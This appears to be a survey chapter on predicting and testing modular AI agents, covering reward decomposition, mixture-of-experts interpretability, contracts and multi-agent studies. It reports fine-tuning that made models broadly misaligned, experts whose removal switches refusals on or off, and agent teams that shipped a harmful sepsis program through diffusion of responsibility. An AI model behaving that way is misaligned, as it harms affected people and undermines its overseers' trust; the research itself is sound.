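| Brush wear | −0.3 |

The drawbacks add up to 3.9. Cleaning alone, at 3.3, doesn't outweigh them, but cleaning and pest control together come to 4.3, so these two make up the case for sweeping. The method then selects the fewest drawbacks that would outweigh this case without its smallest reason, pest control. Battery and noise are enough, at 3.6. The owner therefore needs to consider only these four modules and can ignore floor care and brush wear.

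### Forecasts of the wrong future

These differences always show why the agent chose its action, because it used the same numbers to choose. Whether they also match what will happen depends on how the parts learned.

Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid game from egocentric parts, each of which estimates future rewards as though it will control every later move. The agent stopped directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. It did this because the treasure part gave walking into the wall nearly as much value as taking the treasure, on the assumption that the treasure would be taken later. The gold part added a further bonus for any move that kept the game going, on the assumption that some gold would be collected. Anyone reading these values as a plan would have expected the agent to collect both.

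Parts that learn with Sarsa have a milder problem. Their values are correct for the agent as it behaved in training, when it made some moves at random, but the finished agent no longer makes those moves. The remedy is to find the action that the whole would choose next and have every part value that action:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+).$$

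The arrow means the old value moves towards the new one. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when the values are stored in a table, the total and each part's share of it converge to the correct values for the best policy. As with empathic planning, replacing one module then makes the other modules' explanations out of date.

The method revealed faults that the total would have hidden. The designers of a simulated moon-landing game had added small rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad to make learning easier. Those rewards turned out to determine almost every decision, even near the ground, while the penalty for crashing had little effect. In the version with egocentric parts, some parts that could only receive penalties forecast large positive totals, and Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. These discoveries are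 useful, but experts made them while debugging their own agents.

### Whether such explanations help people predict

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the explanations on 124 people with no background in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack at each of 14 decision points. One group saw bars showing the agent's forecasts for six types of reward, another saw maps of what had most affected those forecasts, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants had to predict each choice before seeing it and any explanation, so an explanation could only help them predict later choices.

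People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent's decision-making significantly better than those who saw neither, and people who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even though it never did so if it had another option. Sarsa produced this false expectation because the agent had sometimes hit friendly targets at random during training.

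People's accuracy in predicting the agent's actions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved as it saw more explanations. When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, all four groups did worse than random guessing. At one of these decisions, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong, apparently because they overlooked the agent's objective of preserving its own health. At three other decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst and those with neither did best. A simple rule like "it attacks the weakest enemy" happened to work there, and some people with more information tried to use all of it.

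Fourteen decisions may be too few to learn from. A more basic problem is that the bars for one decision show how large each forecast was in that situation, but predicting a decision in a new situation requires knowing how large each forecast will be there.

Later studies have mostly asked people to identify an agent's priorities, which is easier. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) had 127 people judge driving agents and 159 judge Pac-Man agents. Reward bars significantly improved the judgements in both games, but people still had difficulty when priorities were close. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people compared its priorities correctly 44% of the time when shown bars from typical situations and 18% when shown videos of such situations.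 The agents learned with the egocentric rule, so the bars may well have given inaccurate estimates of future reward while still revealing priorities.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. In two experiments with driving agents, people answered 45% and 48% of questions correctly with bars alone, 42% and 40% with videos alone, and 64% and 63% with both. But participants didn't enjoy the combination, and 26 of the 49 in the second experiment ranked it last.

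*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether people could identify which of several goals a game-playing agent had. They succeeded 53.0% of the time with the best type of explanation and 34.9% with the next best, both of which were meant to describe the agent's future. Researchers are still developing explanations based on expected reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten such methods, many of which use reward decomposition, and 16 that instead describe expected future situations. There is still little evidence that any of these methods lets an ordinary user predict an agent's next action.

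### Experts that nobody labelled

The designer of a modular agent chooses the label for each subpolicy. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts language model, all the experts learn from one loss, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each expert does. Three studies from 2026 reach conclusions about this that seem to conflict.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that the router gives much of its weight to largely the same experts whatever the subject. They sorted the questions of a large multiple-choice exam into nine domains, such as law and business, physics, and the humanities, and averaged the weight that the router gave each expert in each domain. From the experts that ranked among the most used in more than 80% of the domains, they selected those with the best combination of high and steady rank. In the layers they describe in detail, these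 "standing committees" had two to five members and received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the router's weight. The highest share went to four of the 64 experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each of which received about 36 times as much weight as the average expert outside the committee.

The overlap measured on the exam may be too high, because the averages come from the last token of each question, which in a multiple-choice prompt is probably the same answer cue in every subject. Committee membership also depends on how many experts run at once. When Wang and colleagues set the model OLMoE to use six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the committee members remained.

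Wang and colleagues also masked the committee in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Masking it in a late layer cut correct answers from 39% to 3% and raised unanswered questions from 3% to 38%. Only about 5% of the answers the model still gave were right, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. The masking seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer, and not just its knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with masking other experts, so it's unclear how much of the damage is specific to the committee.

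Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic about labels. They measure how strongly expert $i$ acts on a token $x$ by

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert,$$

the router's weight multiplied by the size of the expert's output. For each of several hundred experts in three models, they gave a language model 20 passages in which this number peaked, together with the words that the expert made more likely there, and asked for a one-sentence label. A language model then used the label to sort 20 other passages, half of which had activated the expert. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, the measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The labels mostly described small jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or completing the names of chemicals.

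A label could fit these passages without describing the expert's effect, so Herbst and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from the labels alone for 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that did most to promote the expected next word, but OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts for each token, so nearly any expert that runs will be in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but an expert chosen at random would be left out 87.5% of the time. The better evidence is that the router consistently selected the expert for its own sentences and usually left it out for the others.

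Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) conclude in *RouterInterp* that each expert serves many small and often unrelated domains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. For every expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it. They also grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster, whereas 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

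Expecting a single cluster is a harsh test. Anatomy, diseases and surgery could easily belong to different clusters, and a purely medical expert would then fail the test. It is harder to explain how the expert for code and spices could cover a single domain.

### Why the studies disagree

Lasy and colleagues also tested labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method against their own, longer descriptions, which draw on 45 features per expert. The scores are again F1:

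| Source of the description | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues' features | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| List of the expert's most frequent words | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The same method scores above 0.8 in one paper and 0.31 in the other, partly because the tests contain different proportions of positive examples. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of passages with and without the expert, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 with and 85 without, which is close to how often the router selects an expert in practice. Suppose a label correctly predicts 80% of the passages that use an expert and wrongly predicts 20% of the others. It would score 0.80 on the balanced test but 0.55 on the other, where it would produce 12 correct hits and 17 false alarms.

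The choice of passages probably accounts for much of the rest. Herbst and colleagues drew their positive examples from the moments when an expert acted most strongly, while Lasy and colleagues accepted any passage in which the router selected the expert. They also told their judge to reject matches based on a word alone. An expert may do one recognisable job when it acts most strongly and other things when it acts less strongly. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels drawn from the strongest moments were so narrow that they scored zero on the broader test.

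The finding about committees is consistent with the other two. An expert that handles "the", or the opening of a question, does a narrow job that comes up in every domain. Wang and colleagues observed that words like these went to the same committee members across domains, while technical terms went to many different experts. Herbst and colleagues likewise found that experts in late layers look much more specialised when the vocabulary is divided into 5,000 small groups rather than ten broad ones. All three studies therefore count against the idea that each domain, such as law or biology, has its own expert.

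Researchers still dispute whether one sentence can describe an expert. The measures don't fully settle this, but Lasy and colleagues' test is more relevant for anyone who wants to know everything an expert does. Even their own descriptions leave a lot out. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, they missed about a third of the actual uses, and more than half of the uses they predicted were wrong.

### Shared components and shared work

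A component isn't necessarily responsible for a task just because disabling it hurts the task, though researchers often draw that conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five dense language models, in which every token passes through every component, on six tasks such as addition and school science questions. They identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for each task, then compared the effect of disabling a task's own set with the effect of disabling another task's set. With one method of identifying components, disabling the task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's set. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

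Individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the important ones changed from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up less than 5% of the important neurons in a typical example. Large components were reliable but served every task. An expert is between a neuron and a large component in size, so it may well be partly shared across tasks and partly inconsistent across examples.

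The two methods also selected quite different components. Their sets for the same task overlapped by only 23%, whereas the first method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Switching methods could therefore change the components' labels considerably.

Shared components can still play similar roles in models fine-tuned on different data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a dense 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which made each copy broadly misaligned. They transplanted 368 attention heads from each copy into the original model, one at a time, and ranked them by how far each moved the original model's activity towards that of misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

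Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers:

| Copy | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

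They also swapped the three shared heads between copies. On average, another copy's heads restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that a copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The shared heads therefore appear to be partly interchangeable, which overlap alone would not have shown. The test was small, with nine prompts and fixed answers that all came from the medical copy. All three copies also started from the same model, so it is not very surprising that training changed them in the same places.

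Safety behaviour in mixture-of-experts models is also hard to attribute to dedicated experts. Lasy and colleagues mention an experiment in which disabling a small set of experts reliably switched refusals on or off. They object that this shows only that those experts contribute to refusal, not that refusal is their only function. Research from June 2026 found that refusal is spread unevenly across such models and does not depend on any single mechanism.

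### Labels on separately trained experts

A label is most reliable when the part's output directly describes its objective. The cleaning module outputs a forecast of cleaning reward, so the owner can run the whole robot and compare the forecast with the total cleaning reward it earns. A language-model expert outputs internal signals that later layers transform. Its label can suggest where to look when something goes wrong and roughly what the expert does when most active, but it can't establish that the expert does nothing else, or that removing the expert would remove that behaviour without affecting anything else.

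Separate training should make such labels somewhat more reliable, because the developer knows which data and rewards shaped each expert and can run it without the others. It may also weaken two pressures that, according to Lasy and colleagues, push unrelated topics into one expert, since neither acts on an expert that trains on mathematics alone. The first arises when the router learns alongside the experts. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, so training favours combining them. The second comes from the penalty developers usually apply when the router uses experts unequally. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router can avoid that penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts.

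But an expert's label still describes what it was trained for, which is not the same as what it does. A mathematics expert also has to process ordinary words like "the" in a proof, and BAR's mathematics training changed how often the model refused harmful requests. Knowing which expert acted may also be uninformative, since BAR works best when all five experts run for every token. When a router does select experts, as in TrinityX, someone also has to check its selections.

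None of the 2026 studies of routing looked at separately trained experts, so the case for better labels rests on reasoning about training rather than on measurements. A direct test would be to repeat Lasy and colleagues' cluster count on a model like BAR and on a jointly trained model of the same size. If separate training works as its advocates hope, the experts' features should fall into clearly fewer clusters than those in the jointly trained model.

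## Predicting and testing the whole

Even with an accurate label for every expert, a developer would still have to predict what the combined model will do. The accuracy of that prediction depends on who makes it, what they know and how far ahead they look.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds all three into a definition, which *PredictaBoard* (2025) applies to language models. Take a family $\mathcal{F}_b$ of predictors that share a limited budget $b$ of data, memory and computation. A system's unpredictability is the lowest expected loss that any of them can achieve:

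$$\min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\Big[S\big(\hat p(V_{t+h} \mid H_{\le t}),\, V_{t+h}\big)\Big].$$

Here $H_{\le t}$ is the history up to now, $V_{t+h}$ is the outcome $h$ steps later, and $S$ penalises wrong forecasts. The outcome is usually a summary such as "safe" or "correct", which is easier to forecast than each individual action. The household robot's owner may be sure the floor will be clean by morning without knowing whether the robot will sweep or vacuum.

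Average performance doesn't determine predictability. In the paper's example, six self-driving systems all score 62.5% on average. One system's failures depend only on how winding the road is, so a simple predictor can anticipate them, while another's follow no obvious pattern. Randomness also limits how accurate predictions can be. If a robot vacuums with probability 0.7, even the best forecast, 0.7, has an average squared error of 0.21. A robot that always fails is perfectly predictable, so an owner needs good behaviour as well as predictability.

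### Forecasts from the parts and from the record

An observer can forecast a composite agent's behavior from its parts and the rule that combines them, or from a record of what the whole agent has done. For example, an agent stays put between two goals, each worth 1, because its parts' values add up to 1.8 for staying and 1 for going. Testing each part alone would suggest that the agent goes to a goal. Adding the parts' values correctly predicts that it stays, as does a recording of the whole agent. If one goal's reward rises to 10 and the discount factor remains 0.9, staying scores 9.9 and going to that goal scores 10, so the agent leaves. Adding the values still gives the right forecast, but the earlier recording would wrongly suggest that the agent stays.

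Knowing how often each part chooses each option may not be enough to predict the whole either. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents sent requests to two services, one of which could complete six jobs and the other two. In two models, agents chose each service about as often when everyone in a group received the same random number as when they received different numbers, yet the groups' results differed markedly. A calculation shows how this can happen. If each agent independently picks the larger service with probability 2/3, the group completes about 7.3 jobs on average. If all nine always make the same choice, still picking the larger service with probability 2/3, the average falls to about 4.7.

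*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a similar effect in traffic, where agents running on the same model responded alike to a shared warning. It recommends testing whole populations, because sensible individual responses can produce a poor result overall.

Forecasts also get harder over longer tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally ran each question or task at least 30 times on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. They split the errors into a part that recurs and a part that varies from run to run. The varying share, which they call incoherence, rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. We may therefore be able to estimate from past runs how often a long task fails, but not predict what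 the next failure will look like. Because incoherence is a share of the errors, though, a model can make fewer errors overall and still score as more incoherent. The study tested single models, and nobody seems to have measured whether building an agent from separate parts raises or lowers incoherence.

### Safe parts with an unsafe combination

Forecasting from the parts is riskiest when a tester checks each one for a dangerous ability and then assumes that the whole lacks it too. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that this assumption can fail. The smallest example has two harmless abilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, a forbidden ability $f$, and one rule: whoever has both $u_1$ and $u_2$ also gains $f$. Let $\mathrm{cl}(X)$ be everything that an agent can reach from the abilities in $X$. Then

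$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ passes the test, but an agent with both can reach $f$. For example, one module in a house might be able to unlock the front door and another to switch off the alarm, but only the two together can let somebody in unnoticed.

The proof doesn't require either agent to learn, deceive anyone or malfunction. It needs only a single rule with two inputs, because if every rule had one input, one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied combinations of harmless permissions for decades.

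The theorem assumes so little that it can't show how common the problem is. Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once. An automated rule identified many of these steps, and they were ordinary dependencies between tools, so the figure isn't a rate of dangerous combinations. The theorem is also only about what agents can do. A robot that could let in a burglar may have no tendency to do so, and the result isn't evidence for emergent goals.

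A designer who checks the parts one at a time can guarantee that the whole can't reach $f$, by making sure that no part has $u_1$ or can acquire it. The check has to look for the ingredients of $f$ as well as $f$ itself. Spera therefore goes too far in concluding that no architecture that relies on checking its components individually can guarantee a safe whole, however careful the design. With a complete list of rules, a computer can also quickly work out everything the combined agent can reach. Such a list is realistic for door locks and alarms, but nobody has one for the abilities of large language models.

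### Contracts between parts

In Spera's example, the agent with $u_1$ is safe only if nobody supplies $u_2$. Engineers can write such conditions into contracts, which state what a part must achieve and what it may assume.

In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) give each part a set of states in which it may start, a set in which it must finish, a time limit and a minimum probability of success. A planner chooses which part runs next. They prove that if every part meets its minimum from every permitted starting state, the whole system succeeds with at least the probability the planner calculates. For parts that run in a fixed order, that probability is the product of their minimum probabilities.

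They tested this in a simulated labyrinth, where an agent had to reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.95 without touching lava. The shortest route needed four parts. One of them had to cross a room with lava and needed a success rate of 0.97, but it had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The planner switched to a longer route that avoided the lava, with five newly trained parts that each had to reach 0.99:

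$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951.$$

The whole agent then met its target, and its measured success rate stayed close to the planner's forecasts throughout training. The agent needed fewer than two million training steps, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth needed about thirty million. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because they had specified where each part of the modular agent should start and finish.

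A later version, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), keeps the same guarantee. Klukas and Neary (2026) extend the approach to agents with different abilities in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*. They prove that if two components meet their contracts and are compatible, the combination meets the combined contract. A designer can then replace one component with any compatible one that meets the same contract. In one experiment, a chess king, knight and rook had to press plates to open gates. When the king did badly at two of its jobs, the planner chose another route and, as training went on, gave some of the work on that route to the knight.

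These guarantees depend on accurate estimates of each part's success rate. Neary and colleagues measured each rate with 300 runs from random starting states. Even 300 successes out of 300 are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, and five parts that each fail 1% of the time use up nearly the whole failure allowance in the labyrinth. The theorem also requires a minimum success rate from every starting state, but an average over random starts can hide one from which a part usually fails. Klukas and Neary also note that their estimates are not certified bounds.

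A more basic limit is that only one subtask runs at a time, and in Klukas and Neary's version the idle agents must not interfere. This suits an agent that hands control from one module to another, but not the robot that adds its modules' Q-values, because that robot follows the sum rather than either module's own policy. A guarantee that the cleaning module will finish in one step if it is in control doesn't apply when the sum selects sweeping.

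A contract also covers only the outcomes written into it. The robot could start shutting the kitchen door every night without breaking any contract about crumbs or noise.

### Testing for stable choices

Deployed language models rarely come with contracts of this kind, so testers have to rely on behaviour. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether nine models followed a coherent policy in three simulated jobs. By coherent they mean that a model's choices ignore irrelevant changes to a situation and respond consistently to relevant ones. They set four conditions:

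1. Verdict stability: rewording a situation doesn't change the choice.
2. Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the choice may change in one direction but may not swing back and forth.
3. Decisiveness: the model doesn't choose each option about half the time.
4. Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authority permits it, the model takes it.

In one job, the model monitors a chemical leak and decides whether to intervene immediately, which its instructions forbid without a manager's approval. In another, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, it decides whether to answer a question about data policy directly or send a link. Libert and colleagues wrote each situation in five wordings at five levels of stakes, and added versions in which new information made one option clearly right. Each model went through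 10,500 trials.

The score for each job combines the four conditions and runs from 0 to 1. The table gives four of the nine models, including the ones with the highest and lowest averages. The last column shows the largest difference rewording made to how often a model took an action, with the stakes held fixed.

| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Sales | Average | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
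| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 points |

No model met all four conditions in all three jobs, and rewording changed the scores of eight of the nine models by more than 50 points in at least one case. A model's record in one job also poorly predicted its record in another, as Gemini's scores show.

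Some of the conditions are debatable. A model that takes an action exactly half the time scores zero for decisiveness, even though an observer could forecast that rate perfectly and both options may be defensible. A rigid rule scores well on most of the conditions, and Libert and colleagues warn that training on the score might encourage rigidity. Three scripted dilemmas are also a small sample. But a shift of 99 points between two wordings of the same facts is hard to defend.

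Libert and colleagues tested only whole models, so their results don't show whether combining parts causes instability. A composite of stable experts might be unstable because its router reacts to wording, or the experts might already be unstable. Running the same trials on each expert and then on the whole model would distinguish these explanations.

### Groups of agents

Studies of agent teams do compare a whole with its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders, all given the same tasks and running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a trade-off.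 The test set had 28 cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a test of the single agent nor the gap on one task would have predicted the gap on the other.

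Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one module, and often nobody ran the finished program on real data or fixed the harm it would cause. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. This doesn't prove the cause, because the model that labelled these behaviours knew each run's final result. The link was also weaker for the recommender.

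Their interventions provide firmer evidence. Appointing one coder as safety lead and giving everyone a written safety specification brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. For the recommender, the same changes closed most of the gap for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. Group chats and mutual review did not work reliably.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user, which is closer to parts with separate objectives. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a budget that is too small for all their computing jobs. The table shows how much of the best achievable value each arrangement delivered:

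| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves every user | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents never acted. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could exchange messages, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The causes differed between settings. When personal assistants arranged a shared order or booking, the agent that placed it was nearly always sent one user's special request, but had that message in its context only about half to two thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The request was then honoured in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. In a clinic with a full calendar, better instructions raised the Opus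 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent that served every patient reached 84.3%, so separate agents do not necessarily do worse.

Little of this transfers directly to the parts of one agent. A Q-value module outputs its values at every step, and it cannot defer to other modules or leave their messages unread. An arbitrator that receives all those values is more like the single agent serving every user than like the team. The sizes of the gaps are therefore almost no evidence about modular reinforcement learning, and even less about experts inside one network. They are more relevant to composites of language models that have separate contexts and pass each other text, such as a writer with several run-time critics, where each critic might well leave a problem for another to raise.

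A developer can test a composite agent with the method used in both studies. Each study compared the whole with a single agent on the same task, found gaps that varied widely between tasks, and then changed one feature at a time to look for the cause.

### A test plan for a composite agent

Before each trial, the tester should write down one forecast based on the parts and the rule for combining them, and another based on the whole agent's record. The tester can then compare the forecasts' squared errors to see which is more accurate. If the forecast from the parts is no more accurate than the one from the record, even in new situations, studying the parts has not helped predict the agent's behavior. The tester should also list what each part can do and work out what the parts can do together.

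The tester then makes four kinds of change. For the household robot, they could look like this:

| Change | Trial | Forecast from the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives in conflict | Move the sleeper closer in five steps, and repeat each step with irrelevant changes, such as a different floor colour | The adding robot switches only to quieter actions, at the same distance whatever the colour |
| A part replaced | Install another cleaning module that behaves identically when it runs alone | The adding robot may still change its choice, unless the new module's values also match |
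| A reward rescaled | Multiply the cleaning module's rewards by ten and retrain it | The adding robot starts to vacuum, while one that uses Arbi-Q does not change |
| The history varied | Begin the same evening with the vacuum cleaner off, then with it already running | The adding robot sweeps both times, while the robot with two vetoes carries on as it was |

Each trial needs many repetitions, because even if the robot sweeps in all of 20 runs, it might still do something else up to 14% of the time. The tester should also combine changes, such as replacing a module and varying the history, since a new module may cause trouble only from one starting point.

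To test a composite of language models, the tester can vary the wording of requests instead of the floor colour. The conflicts should occur within a single request, such as a question that is both urgent and risky to answer. Each expert should also answer the same requests alone, so the tester can see whether an unstable answer comes from an expert or from the router.

If a forecast fails only after a module is replaced, that suggests the other parts had adapted to the old module. If it fails only after a rewording, that suggests a problem in the router or an expert. If the whole agent repeatedly brings about an outcome that neither forecast allowed for, the tester should block its usual route to that outcome and see whether it finds another.
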